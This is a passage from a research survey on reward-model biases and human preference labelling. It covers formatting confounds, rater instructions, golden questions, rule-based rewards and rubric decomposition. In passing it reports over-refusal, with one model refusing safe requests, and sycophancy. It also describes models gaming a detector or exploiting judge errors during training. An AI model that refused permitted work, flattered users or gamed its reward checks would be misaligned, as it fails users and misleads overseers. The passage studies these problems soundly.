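The sum of the content score and the format score has to predict the labels. A regularisation penalty discourages correlation between the content score and the number of bold phrases or list items, and encourages that correlation for the format score. The developer then uses only the content score.

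With the correction, the reward model scored the bold version higher 50.5% of the time, down from 89%, and the version with a list higher 53% of the time, down from 92.5%. Accuracy on the other tests stayed about the same or improved. The researchers had to skip the penalty for batches that contained no formatted responses, because applying it to every batch lowered accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons by up to ten percentage points.

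A reward model should choose the more structured response 50% of the time only if formatting has no value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more structured version nearly 90% of the time, perhaps because it was easier to read. If so, a neutral reward model would ignore something users want.

Removing a correlation with length can also remove credit for useful content, just as controlling a leaderboard for length can. A causal form of regularisation would penalise the reward model only for scoring the two answers in a counterfactual pair differently. A long answer could then still score highly for its content, but not for padding. How well this works would depend on whether the rewriting preserves the content.

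A correction may also not work on new data. Wang and colleagues subtracted a verbosity penalty from each of ArmoRM's component scores, choosing its size so that the scores did not correlate with rated verbosity in UltraFeedback. ArmoRM later labelled most of the data for the four reward models that chose longer responses much more often than people did. The other labels could have caused that preference, or the penalty may not have removed the bias on different prompts.

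Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on sycophantic agreement with a false belief that would keep training from making such agreement more common. In the example where strong training raised agreement from 50% to 70.1%, subtracting 0.85 from the reward of every agreeing response would bring the rate back to 50%. They have not tested this minimal penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a language model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

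A developer can relabel the pairs that contain an unwanted feature, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals. This avoids some of these problems, but the developer must decide which choices were wrong.

### Do the traits of a rater group pass into models?

A reward model could also learn tastes or beliefs peculiar to the people who labelled its data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues offer an indirect test. They measured preferences for six features (bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone) in datasets and in reward models trained on them. One reward model's preferences had the same direction as those in its training data for all six features. For example, emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected responses in its training data, and the model gave lower scores to responses that contained them.

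The biases of Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback, matched its data much less closely. Exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected responses, but Zephyr favoured them 72% of the time. Lists were more common in chosen responses, but Zephyr was neutral towards them. The researchers describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its data, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The comparison also can't isolate the raters' effect, because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses too, and GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels.

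Shapira and colleagues hypothesise that people who label responses to their own prompts may favour agreement because they share the mistake in the prompt. Independent raters are less likely to share it, so their labels should produce less sycophantic models. Arena's voters, who ask their own questions, favoured agreement on invalid moral claims more than the crowdworkers behind Helpful-Harmless did, but this compares labels rather than trained models, so the hypothesis is still a conjecture.

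Researchers could test directly whether reward models learn raters' traits by having two groups of raters label the same pairs and training one model on each group's labels. If the models differed on new pairs in the same way as the groups did, they had probably learned the groups' traits. The researchers would also need to train several models on labels from different random halves of a single group, because two reward models can differ by chance even when their raters have the same tastes.

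## Specifying what raters should judge

A developer who learns that raters prefer bullet points can correct the preference as a bias or train the model to match it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more structured version of an answer nearly 90% of the time. The labels can't show whether those choices were mistakes, because that depends on what the developer wanted the raters to judge.

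### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can have, which researchers rarely make explicit.

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Raters should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In the evidence model, raters supply information the designers lack, such as whether a medicine dose is correct or what a community's tastes and standards are. In the authority model, raters have some right to settle a question because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

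A rater might always pick the bulleted answer when two answers have the same content. The questions in the table are adapted from Coyne's examples.

| Role | What the rater's choice means | A question that suits the role |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A mistake, if the designers prefer prose | Which response best fits our style guide? |
| Evidence about a fact | A mistake, because layout doesn't make a claim true | Given what you know, which response is more accurate? |
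| Evidence about tastes | One observation of what users like | Which response would most users prefer? |
| Authority | A vote | As a representative of the public, how do you think the assistant should lay out its answers? |

Coyne recommends the extension model for most questions of style. No fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The designers may also want evidence about what customers like. On this view, a rater who likes bullet points is wrong only if the designers have decided against them. That seems reasonable for tone, but layout can also affect how well people understand an answer, which a developer could test by asking readers questions about what they just read.

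The raters' role also determines how a developer should check and combine their labels. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the developer can check their labels against the designers' own answers. That check makes no sense in a survey of tastes, where a rater who disagrees with the designers may be the most informative one. Similarly, if 60% of raters like bullet points, a developer who wants raters to extend the designers' judgment can take the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise, but a developer studying tastes needs to keep the 60–40 split.

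Problems arise when a developer mixes incompatible roles. A company might recruit a representative panel to decide how its chatbot handles political questions, then drop the members who disagree with its staff. The remaining panel no longer represents the public. If the company still calls the result the public's decision, it also appears to hand over responsibility it has kept.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

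*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes down one view and asks every rater to apply it. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks raters for their own views and expects those views to differ. A social media company enforcing its rules on hate speech needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

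When raters disagree on prescriptive labels, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, so the developer has something to fix. Disagreement on descriptive labels may instead be a finding about how raters' views differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets fall between the two approaches, because their creators neither enforce one view nor collect enough opinions to describe several.

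Preference datasets often have too few raters per item to show how opinion divides on it. According to Röttger and colleagues, a representative set of opinions on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, but Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset has one rater per pair. Such a dataset can still show average tastes across many pairs.

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to language models and adds a second one, between broad questions, such as which response is better, and questions that name a specific quality, such as honesty. A specific question can still be descriptive, because naming a quality doesn't define it. Broad questions can reveal qualities the developer hadn't thought of, but they don't show why a rater chose a response, and they may encourage shortcuts such as picking the longer one.

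### What a specification contains

An annotation specification sets out in writing what raters should judge, how to weigh it and what to disregard. It starts with the target dimension and specifies whose standard applies. For example, "Choose the more helpful response" does not specify whether raters should consider their own needs, the user's needs or the company's policy.

The specification also needs an order of priority, because the better response on one criterion is often worse on another. Kirk and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its WebGPT raters a list of criteria in descending order of importance. The criteria included whether an answer contained unsupported information and how much of it was irrelevant, though irrelevance could move up the list in extreme cases. Without such a list, one rater might forgive an unsupported claim in a concise answer while another would not.

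Examples show raters how to apply the criteria, and borderline cases are the most useful because raters will agree on the easy ones anyway. For example, a developer can include a correct but preachy refusal and explain how to rank it against a polite refusal and against an answer that should have been a refusal.

The specification should also list features to disregard, such as length or layout. The instructions can instead specify how raters should account for a feature. In early work on summaries, OpenAI asked how good a summary was "given it is X words long", so that raters would judge it against what was possible at that length. DeepMind's GopherCite project told raters that "answers which make you read less are better". A preference for the shorter of two equally good answers is therefore part of GopherCite's target, not a confound.

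Finally, raters should not be forced to state a preference they don't have. They should be able to choose "tie" when they have compared the responses and found them equally good, and "cannot judge" when they lack the knowledge or time to compare them. A developer who records both as ties will treat responses that the rater never compared as equally good.

A tie option can remove a good deal of bias. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, raters who could report no preference did so in 20% of their judgments. If they had been required to choose in those cases, and had picked the more formatted response 70% of the time instead of 50%, the win rate of more formatted responses would have been four percentage points higher across the whole dataset (20% × 20 points).

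### One pair with two instructions

Suppose a user asks what temperature chicken must reach to be safe to eat. Response A has a friendly opening, two headings and a bulleted list about using a thermometer, but gives 63°C, the US guideline for steak. Response B is one plain sentence that gives 74°C, the US guideline for poultry.

The first version of the instruction is "Choose the better response." A rater who doesn't know the right temperature compares a thorough answer with a short one and chooses the thorough one.

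The second version is more specific:

Raters should choose the response that gives the user the more accurate answer, disregarding length, layout and friendliness. Before choosing, they should look up every temperature, dose, date or price. An error that could harm the user should outweigh everything else. Raters should choose "tie" if the responses are equally accurate, and "cannot judge" if they couldn't check them.

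The same rater now looks up the temperature, finds that A could make someone ill and chooses B.

Most of the difference comes from the first rule. A rater given only the layout rule could ignore the headings and still believe that 63°C was correct. The second rule matters if the rater finds the error but likes A's advice about thermometers enough to forgive it.

Under the new instruction, if both responses had given 74°C, the rater would have to choose "tie", even though A's extra advice might well make it the better answer. These labels would measure only accuracy, so a developer who also wants to know which answer is more useful has to ask about that separately.

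### Instructions from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They chose raters for the quality and variety of their conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement. When they later compared the raters' choices with their own, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

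However, the raters had more guidance than this suggests. A page of expanded instructions included worked examples. In one, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact price is a "terrible response" because the model has no access to current fares, while a rough estimate that admits this is a good one. Anthropic also told raters that the assistant should be polite and friendly and should answer practical requests concisely. A preference for friendly responses in these data therefore partly reflects the instructions, though a reader who knew only that raters had picked the "more helpful" response might mistake it for a confound.

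The expanded instructions, which were on a separate page, warned raters that the model often invented websites and told them to fact-check specific claims. Bai and colleagues report that raters still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though opening a link takes seconds. A written warning was clearly not enough, though some raters may never have read it.

OpenAI's approach to InstructGPT was closer to the extension model. As Coyne recounts, the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and screened raters using a cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments. Yet in part of the instructions they told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards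 or their own views. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness helps explain why raters so often disagree, though nobody has tested that.

DeepMind narrowed the question much further for its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). In one task, raters saw a single rule, such as "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." They then tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation and reported whether they had succeeded.

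A rater who likes bullet points has little reason to let them affect a judgment about whether Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, assumed something about the user. That judgment can still be hard, because raters may disagree about what counts as an assumption. Someone also has to choose the rules, and a chatbot can follow all of them and still give poor answers. DeepMind therefore collected overall preferences too. Before choosing a response, raters answered questions about whether the response needed outside knowledge and whether it was plausible and supported by evidence.

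### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Detailed rules let a language model do some of the judging. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed a method for this at OpenAI after running into problems with human labels. In one experiment, some raters judging responses about self-harm had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help a user in another country.

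Those raters weren't careless, since the number could save the life of someone in the United States. The instructions didn't say where the user lived, so they had to assume. A developer could add an instruction that the user might be anywhere, but it would also have to relabel the existing pairs.

Rule-based rewards work as follows:

1. Researchers write a policy that says which requests the model should refuse and how. A good refusal might contain a brief apology and no criticism of the user.
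2. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains judgmental language".
3. A language model reads each response and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A formula combines these probabilities with the score from an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is usually one of the probabilities, and its weight w determines how much the statement counts. To set the weights, the researchers generated responses of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, a judgmental refusal and an answer to the forbidden request. They looked for weights that made the better response in each pair outscore the worse one by at least 1.

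For example, suppose the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 1.2 and a polite one 1.0. The probability of judgmental language is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, and this probability has a weight of −1.5. The judgmental refusal's total falls to −0.23, while the polite refusal's falls only to 0.93. If OpenAI later wanted to treat apologies differently, it could change the rules and refit the weights without collecting new preference labels.

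Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety labels. The raters had detailed guidelines and several months' experience with similar work. They scored responses from 1 to 7, giving a perfect refusal 7 and any response with forbidden content 1. The table shows how the finished models performed when members of the research team judged their responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

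| Training data for safety | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest but refused about one safe request in seven. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues attributed that failure to having too few comparisons for safe requests that included a low-scoring refusal, which left the reward model with little evidence that refusing them was bad. Raters can follow a specification perfectly and still produce poor training data if the responses they are given don't include the mistakes the model needs to learn to avoid.

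The results don't show that rules are better than raters in general. The two methods used different example responses as well as different labels, and the model trained with rules produced some forbidden content. The method also suits refusals unusually well, because a language model can easily check for an apology. Even for refusals, the checking needed a large model. The largest judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%.

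### Training raters and testing them

Raters need practice as well as written instructions. Early OpenAI researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend practice rounds with a researcher on hand, short tasks to limit fatigue, and a small pilot before the main study to find out why raters disagree.

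*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they relied on for each label. In the chicken example, a rater who chose B would mark the rule about harmful errors. A developer who later rewrote that rule would know which labels to collect again.

Developers often check whether raters are paying attention by mixing in test items with known answers, sometimes called golden questions. Anthropic found this hard to do with open-ended conversations. It also tried having raters review one another's conversations, but raters who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, so the scores partly measured how difficult the conversation was.

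Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a test item should have a clear answer and look like any other item. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option" with ordinary comparisons that had a clear winner. Raters who passed the ordinary comparisons did better on the rest of the task than those who failed them, by a wider margin than with the instructed items. Instructed items can identify raters who aren't reading, but not those who read and then guess.

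A few test items are not enough to distinguish a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. Suppose a careful rater answers each item correctly 95% of the time. A second rater who is equally careful on 60% of items but guesses on the rest would be right 77% of the time. The table shows how often each would score at least 85%.

| Number of test items | Careful rater passes | Rater who guesses on 40% passes |
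|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 29% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 8% |

If passing the test earns a bonus, a careful rater who is almost certain to pass may also save effort by being a little less careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues show mathematically that, because of this, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n) for n test items, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. At that rate, going from 25 items to 100 would cut the variance by about 58%. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred items.

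However, their method of finding test items could introduce a confound, because it selects the pairs in which a reward model is most confident about the winner. If the reward model overvalues length, many of the "correct" answers will be the longer ones, and the developer will be paying raters to share the model's bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts review the items. The developer should also balance them, so that the right answer is the longer or more formatted one in only half the pairs. A rater who always picks the longer response would then score 50%.

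The test can only check raters against an agreed answer, so it suits the extension model and questions of fact. In a survey of tastes, it should check only whether raters are reading, because failing someone for preferring prose would bias the results.

Randomising the order of the responses takes little effort and suits every kind of labelling. The developer should shuffle which side each response appears on and the sequence of pairs, and record the order each rater saw. Hiding model names, as Mu and colleagues did, keeps a model's reputation from influencing raters.

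### Do instructions change the labels?

Röttger and colleagues tested this directly, but on hate speech labeling instead of comparisons between responses. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
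| Asked whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement between raters, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa. A short definition did no better than asking raters for their personal opinions. If the same holds for preference labels, adding a one-sentence definition of "helpful" to the instructions may improve agreement very little.

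Guidelines can also raise agreement artificially by pushing raters to give nearly every item the same label. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the published figures imply that the less common label made up 17% to 21% of the labels in every group.

Still, the experiment measured agreement, not validity. Judging a short post against a definition is also simpler than weighing the accuracy, usefulness and tone of two long answers.

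Dsouza and Kovatchev used pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, but varied the format of the task instead of the instructions. The same 33 raters scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5, and on another occasion chose between them in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, a rater's two verdicts on a pair matched only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Two different raters who both compared the responses in pairs agreed about as often, 59% of the time.

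Some of this inconsistency probably comes from unstable preferences rather than the format. The researchers would have needed to repeat one format to tell the two apart. But the result suggests that task design can matter about as much as the choice of rater.

Neither experiment shows whether better instructions reduce a preference for length or formatting. Direct evidence seems scarce, and in 2026 Coyne still listed the effect of instructions on raters' judgments as a topic for future research. There is some reason to doubt that better instructions would help, because when Hosking and colleagues earlier told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of relevance, the raters still found more factual errors in irrelevant responses.

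A fairly simple experiment could randomly assign raters to different instructions and give them all the same two sets of response pairs. In the first set, the responses would differ only in style, to show whether the instructions reduced its effect. In the second, one response in each pair would contain a known error, to show whether the instructions improved accuracy. The error would be in the better-looking response half the time. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in how often raters chose the longer response would take roughly 400 independent judgments per group, and more if each rater supplied several.

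### Whose values do the labels record?

One objection to detailed rules is that they replace raters' values with the developer's. A company that tells raters how to rank every kind of answer about politics or drugs no longer learns what people think. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can leave out minority views if the people who hold them don't help write the rules. Coyne makes the related point that the extension model can leave important decisions to a small group of designers.

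Detailed rules can also make labels less sensible. Kraus and Kroll describe an older study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to make raters agree. The raters were consistent, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would have agreed with that. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to rely on raters' intuition for concepts that people recognise more easily than they can define.

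Vague instructions don't keep the developer's values out, because the developer still chooses the prompts, the responses and the raters, and decides what to do when raters disagree. Written rules at least let other people see the standard and argue with it, as Röttger and colleagues point out. With vague instructions, the standard is whatever the raters had in mind, and the model's users can't examine it.

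This reply works only if the developer publishes the rules. Even then, people who can read a rule may have no power to change it. Publication also doesn't justify rules on matters where the developer has no special claim to decide.

Coyne recommends that developers choose an approach for each quality separately. Qualified raters can give evidence about whether a medicine dose is correct, a representative group can say what its community finds offensive, and the company can set the tone of its product. Coyne favours giving a representative group the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a politically contested question.

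For bullet points, this means telling raters to ignore layout when they judge accuracy, and asking users which layout they prefer when the aim is to choose one. The response rated more accurate may still have the layout users like less, so someone has to decide how much each set of labels should count. Coyne points out that this raises the same question again, because the designers could make that decision themselves, look for evidence or leave it to the public.

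## Splitting one preference into separate judgments

If a rater makes a single choice between the two answers about chicken, the developer can't tell whether the correct temperature or the extra advice about thermometers decided it. If the rater instead judges separately which answer is more accurate and which is more useful, the developer gets two labels and can decide later how much each should count. This method, called decomposition, replaces one overall choice with separate judgments on named criteria and combines them by a stated rule.

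Splitting a preference into separate judgments could reduce a confound such as layout, because a rater asked to judge only accuracy may pay less attention to layout. The developer can also ask raters to score layout separately and leave that rating out of the total score, but this helps only if layout didn't influence their accuracy ratings.

### Forms of decomposition

The simplest way to split a preference is to score every response on the same attributes. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset (2023) and its successor HelpSteer2 (2024), people scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learns to predict the five scores, and the developer chooses how to weight them when adding them up.

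Raters can also label parts of a response. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark problem passages, label the kind of problem, such as irrelevance or falsehood, and note missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem and added their scores with weights. The penalty for a false sentence falls on that sentence, whereas an overall rejection counts against everything in the response.

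In criterion-wise comparison, a person or a language model says which of two responses is better on each criterion, often with the option of a tie. The developer then counts the wins or takes a weighted average.

A prompt-specific rubric is a checklist for a single request. For the chicken question, it might award points for giving 74°C and for telling the user to measure the thickest part of the meat. An expert or a language model writes the checklist, a language model usually checks each response against it, and the score is the total points earned. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has a separate rubric for each conversation. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards also split one judgment into several, but their rules apply across many prompts.

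### What an overall choice hides

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, work out how much an overall choice reveals about one criterion. With their slope parameter set to 1, the two kinds of judgment are:

log-odds(A wins overall) = αΔ + Z

log-odds(A wins on the target) = Δ

Here Δ is A's lead on the target dimension, α is the target's weight in the overall verdict, and Z is the combined effect of every other criterion.

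Suppose accuracy is the target and has a weight of α = 0.2 in the overall verdict. Response A is more accurate by 1, but response B is ahead by 1 on everything else combined (Z = −1). The log-odds that A wins overall are 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so A wins 31% of overall choices. If the judge compares accuracy alone, A wins 73%.

An overall choice also contains much less information about accuracy. Motwani and colleagues measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely a label pins down an unknown quantity. If p_overall and p_target are A's chances of winning each kind of judgment, the ratio is

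information in an overall choice / information in a target judgment = α² × p_overall(1 − p_overall) / [p_target(1 − p_target)]

In this example the ratio is 0.044, so one judgment of accuracy is worth about 23 overall choices. To estimate A's lead in accuracy with a standard error of 0.2, a developer would need about 130 accuracy judgments or 2,900 overall choices. The actual number of overall choices would be higher, because the calculation treats Z as known, and a developer who sees only that A lost can't tell how much of the loss came from accuracy.

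The advantage shrinks if the developer wants to learn about all five criteria, since each pair then requires five answers. It disappears if the developer only wants the weighted total. In the same model, with equal weights and evenly matched responses, five separate answers estimate the total as precisely as five overall choices. The statistical case for splitting the judgment is therefore strongest when a developer cares about one criterion in particular or wants to change the weights later.

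Motwani and colleagues call this analysis informal, and they apply it to automated judges. It also assumes that the judge compares the responses only on the target quality. Suppose instead that Z also affects the judgment, with weight h, so that the log-odds of A winning on accuracy are Δ + hZ. With h = 0.5, A's share of the accuracy judgments falls from 73% to 62%. With h = 1 the two responses tie, and with h = 1.5 A wins only 38%. A developer would then have precise "accuracy" labels that mostly favour the less accurate response.

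One quality of an answer can affect how people rate another. The experiment with assertive and cautious answers suggested that a confident tone can lower the number of factual errors raters report, even when they are looking specifically for errors.

### Do raters keep the criteria apart?

A study of AI-written literature reviews offers weak evidence that they don't. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to compare pairs of reviews on outline, content and references. The review that won on content also won on outline 69.4% of the time, but on references only 55.6% of the time.

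Guo and colleagues infer that headings and section titles influenced the specialists' judgments of content. They argue that if people judged content in isolation, those judgments would agree with the other two about equally often, at a rate close to chance. That doesn't follow, because a system that organises a review well may also write better content. The automated judge in the same study scored outlines and content separately, and its average outline and content scores for the 11 systems still have a rank correlation of about 0.3, compared with 0.45 for the specialists' rankings.

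The comparison also seems to rest on only nine systems, since the percentages and rank correlations all match what nine would produce. In that case, content and outline agree on 25 of 36 pairs of systems, and content and references agree on 20. If so, the apparent interference is a difference of only five pairs. Guo and colleagues suggest a better test, removing the structural cues and having people judge the content alone.

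In *SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners compared two Japanese recordings of a line with the English original. They first chose the better recording overall, then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts (such as clipping or noise). They could call a tie on any of the five dimensions but not on the overall choice.

Three people usually judged each pair. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted B's votes from A's and divided by the number of raters. They added the five results with equal weights and used the sum in a simple regression to predict the majority's overall choice. The predictions were right for 93.0% of 302 pairs and, in a similar test, for 82.6% of 293 pairs of Spanish recordings.

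This could mean that the five dimensions cover nearly everything listeners care about. But the same people gave both sets of answers, starting with the overall choice, so some may have adjusted their later answers to justify that choice. Huo and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show that the list is complete or that the dimensions cause the overall preference.

Listeners called ties in 55.1% of their judgments on individual dimensions, so they didn't simply copy their overall verdict to all five. But a listener could still have justified an overall choice by favouring the same recording on one or two dimensions and calling the rest ties. Predicting one group's overall choices from another group's separate judgments would be more informative. The existing data include 30 pairs that 20 people judged, which would be enough for a small version of this test.

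More criteria also make the task harder. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences between AI-generated images of public spaces, working with community organisations in Montreal. Participants compared images on accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity, using a slider for each criterion. In a pilot, participants had difficulty judging all six at once and felt they were making less progress. The extra sliders also left less room for the images, which made spatial details harder to assess.

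The researchers therefore showed three criteria, chosen at random, for each pair of images. They wanted to limit fatigue, but they didn't measure it or compare the quality of labels collected with three criteria and with six. Random selection also leaves less data on how the criteria relate to one another, because each criterion appears in half of the comparisons but any two appear together in only a fifth.

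### What a high correlation shows

If raters who score a response highly for fluency nearly always score it highly for accuracy too, the cause may be a halo effect, or better models may write responses that are both fluent and accurate. The correlation has at least two other possible causes.

The criteria may overlap in meaning. In HelpSteer2, for example, scores for helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated, which is unsurprising because a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Agreement between criteria also depends on the choice of responses. If a dataset pairs excellent answers with gibberish, almost any two criteria will agree, even if raters could easily tell the criteria apart in closer cases.

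A low correlation doesn't prove that raters judged the criteria separately, because random error lowers correlations. If half the variance in each set of scores is random error, two criteria with a true correlation of 1 will have an observed correlation of only 0.5.

Researchers can investigate the correlation between fluency and accuracy scores by having different people score each criterion, so that one rater's impression of fluency can't affect both scores. A drop in the correlation would suggest that some of it came from individual raters' halo effects. But if fluent writing makes everyone overestimate accuracy, the correlation will remain even with separate raters.

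Counterfactual pairs can detect that shared bias. If two responses make the same claims but the more fluent one consistently scores higher for accuracy, fluency is influencing the accuracy judgments.

### Choosing the weights

A developer who has separate judgments still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose response A beats response B by 1 on usefulness and 0.5 on tone but loses by 2 on accuracy. With equal weights, B wins by 0.17. If usefulness gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, A wins by 0.125 on the same ratings.

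The choice of weights appears to matter little in some published results. In the speech study, a regression that gave each dimension its own weight predicted 92.1% of overall choices, slightly fewer than the equal-weight version. In SurveyLens, learning separate weights for each academic discipline raised agreement with specialists by less than one percentage point.

These averages include many pairs in which the criteria agree. If A is better on every criterion, it will score higher under any set of positive weights. The weights can change the result only in pairs where the criteria conflict, such as when the more polished response is less accurate. A developer who wants to know whether the weights handle a confound should therefore test them on such pairs.

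Learning the weights from overall choices can bring the confound back. In the invented example from the start, raters gave quality a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.5. If the developer collects clean scores for both and fits weights to predict overall choices, the fit will recover the same weights, and the worse but more polished response will again score higher. Decomposition helps here only if the developer replaces the learned weight on polish with zero.

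SurveyLens learned its weights from Gemini 3 Pro's overall preferences, so they may include that model's stylistic preferences. Its fitting procedure also rules out negative weights. NVIDIA, by contrast, gave verbosity a negative weight in reward models trained on HelpSteer2, so a longer answer needed higher scores on the other attributes to offset the penalty.

Even when all criteria are weighted equally, a rubric can favour one kind of quality by listing more criteria for it. If a rubric lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, coherence and organisation, accuracy makes up a fifth of the total score. Clarity, coherence and organisation, on which a well-formatted answer might score highly, make up three-fifths.

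A weighted sum also can't express every priority. Under the specification in the chicken example, an error that could harm the user should outweigh everything else. If such an error loses five points and six minor virtues earn one point each, a dangerous answer can still outscore a safe one. The developer could instead apply a gate, a rule that rejects any response with such an error before the other scores are added up.

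The rule for combining separate judgments sometimes discards most of what raters said. *LIVS* reduced the judgments to a single winner by majority vote before training an image model. If one image wins on comfort and invitingness and the other wins on accessibility, a majority vote over those three criteria records the first image as better and discards the accessibility judgment.

When residents later compared the trained model's images with the original model's, about 700 judgments favoured the trained model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The trained model won 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference but only a third of the total. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that cities should treat the neutral answers as useful evidence for public decisions instead of forcing them into an optimisation target.

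### When a criterion is missing

When raters make an overall choice, they can take into account a quality that the developer never thought of. Separate judgments leave out any quality that isn't on the list, at least if raters judge each criterion without being influenced by other qualities, so training can improve the listed qualities while making all the others worse.

Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality, averaged across four criteria, peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Language models judged the stories during training, so some of the decline could come from the story-writing models learning to exploit their judge's mistakes.

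The Rubric Curriculum RL method adds another criterion every 100 steps until it has 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. When the last criterion, originality and unresolved mystery, is added, it counts for 50% of the reward and each of the other 12 counts for about 4%. These weights are meant to direct the model's learning at that stage, and they would be odd priorities for judging a finished story. Removing the extra weight lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model only slightly, from 73.9% to 72.1%.

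A developer can look for missing criteria by still asking for an overall preference alongside the separate judgments. In the speech study, the sum of the five dimensions failed to predict 7% of overall choices. Some of those failures are probably noise, but if listeners kept choosing the recording with the lower sum because its voice suited the character, the developer would have found a sixth dimension. The developer would have to read or listen to these cases before adding a criterion, because the unexplained preference could also be a confound.

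### Rubrics written by language models

Writing a good rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, so developers increasingly have language models do it. For SurveyLens, a language model started with broad criteria from earlier evaluations, adapted them to published reviews in each of ten disciplines, and merged the results into one rubric per discipline.

Guo and colleagues then showed specialists three rubrics without saying where they came from and asked which best suited their field. The specialists chose the one for their own discipline in 85.3% of 252 cases, another discipline's in 12.7% and a generic one in 2.0%.

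The specialists chose their own discipline's content criteria 88.6% of the time, which shows that the rubrics describe each field recognisably. But people can recognise a sensible list of criteria without being able to apply it in a way that others would agree with. An automated judge applying the computer science criteria to content picked the same winner as computer scientists only 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The two results come from different people, since the specialists who chose the rubrics worked in fields other than computer science.

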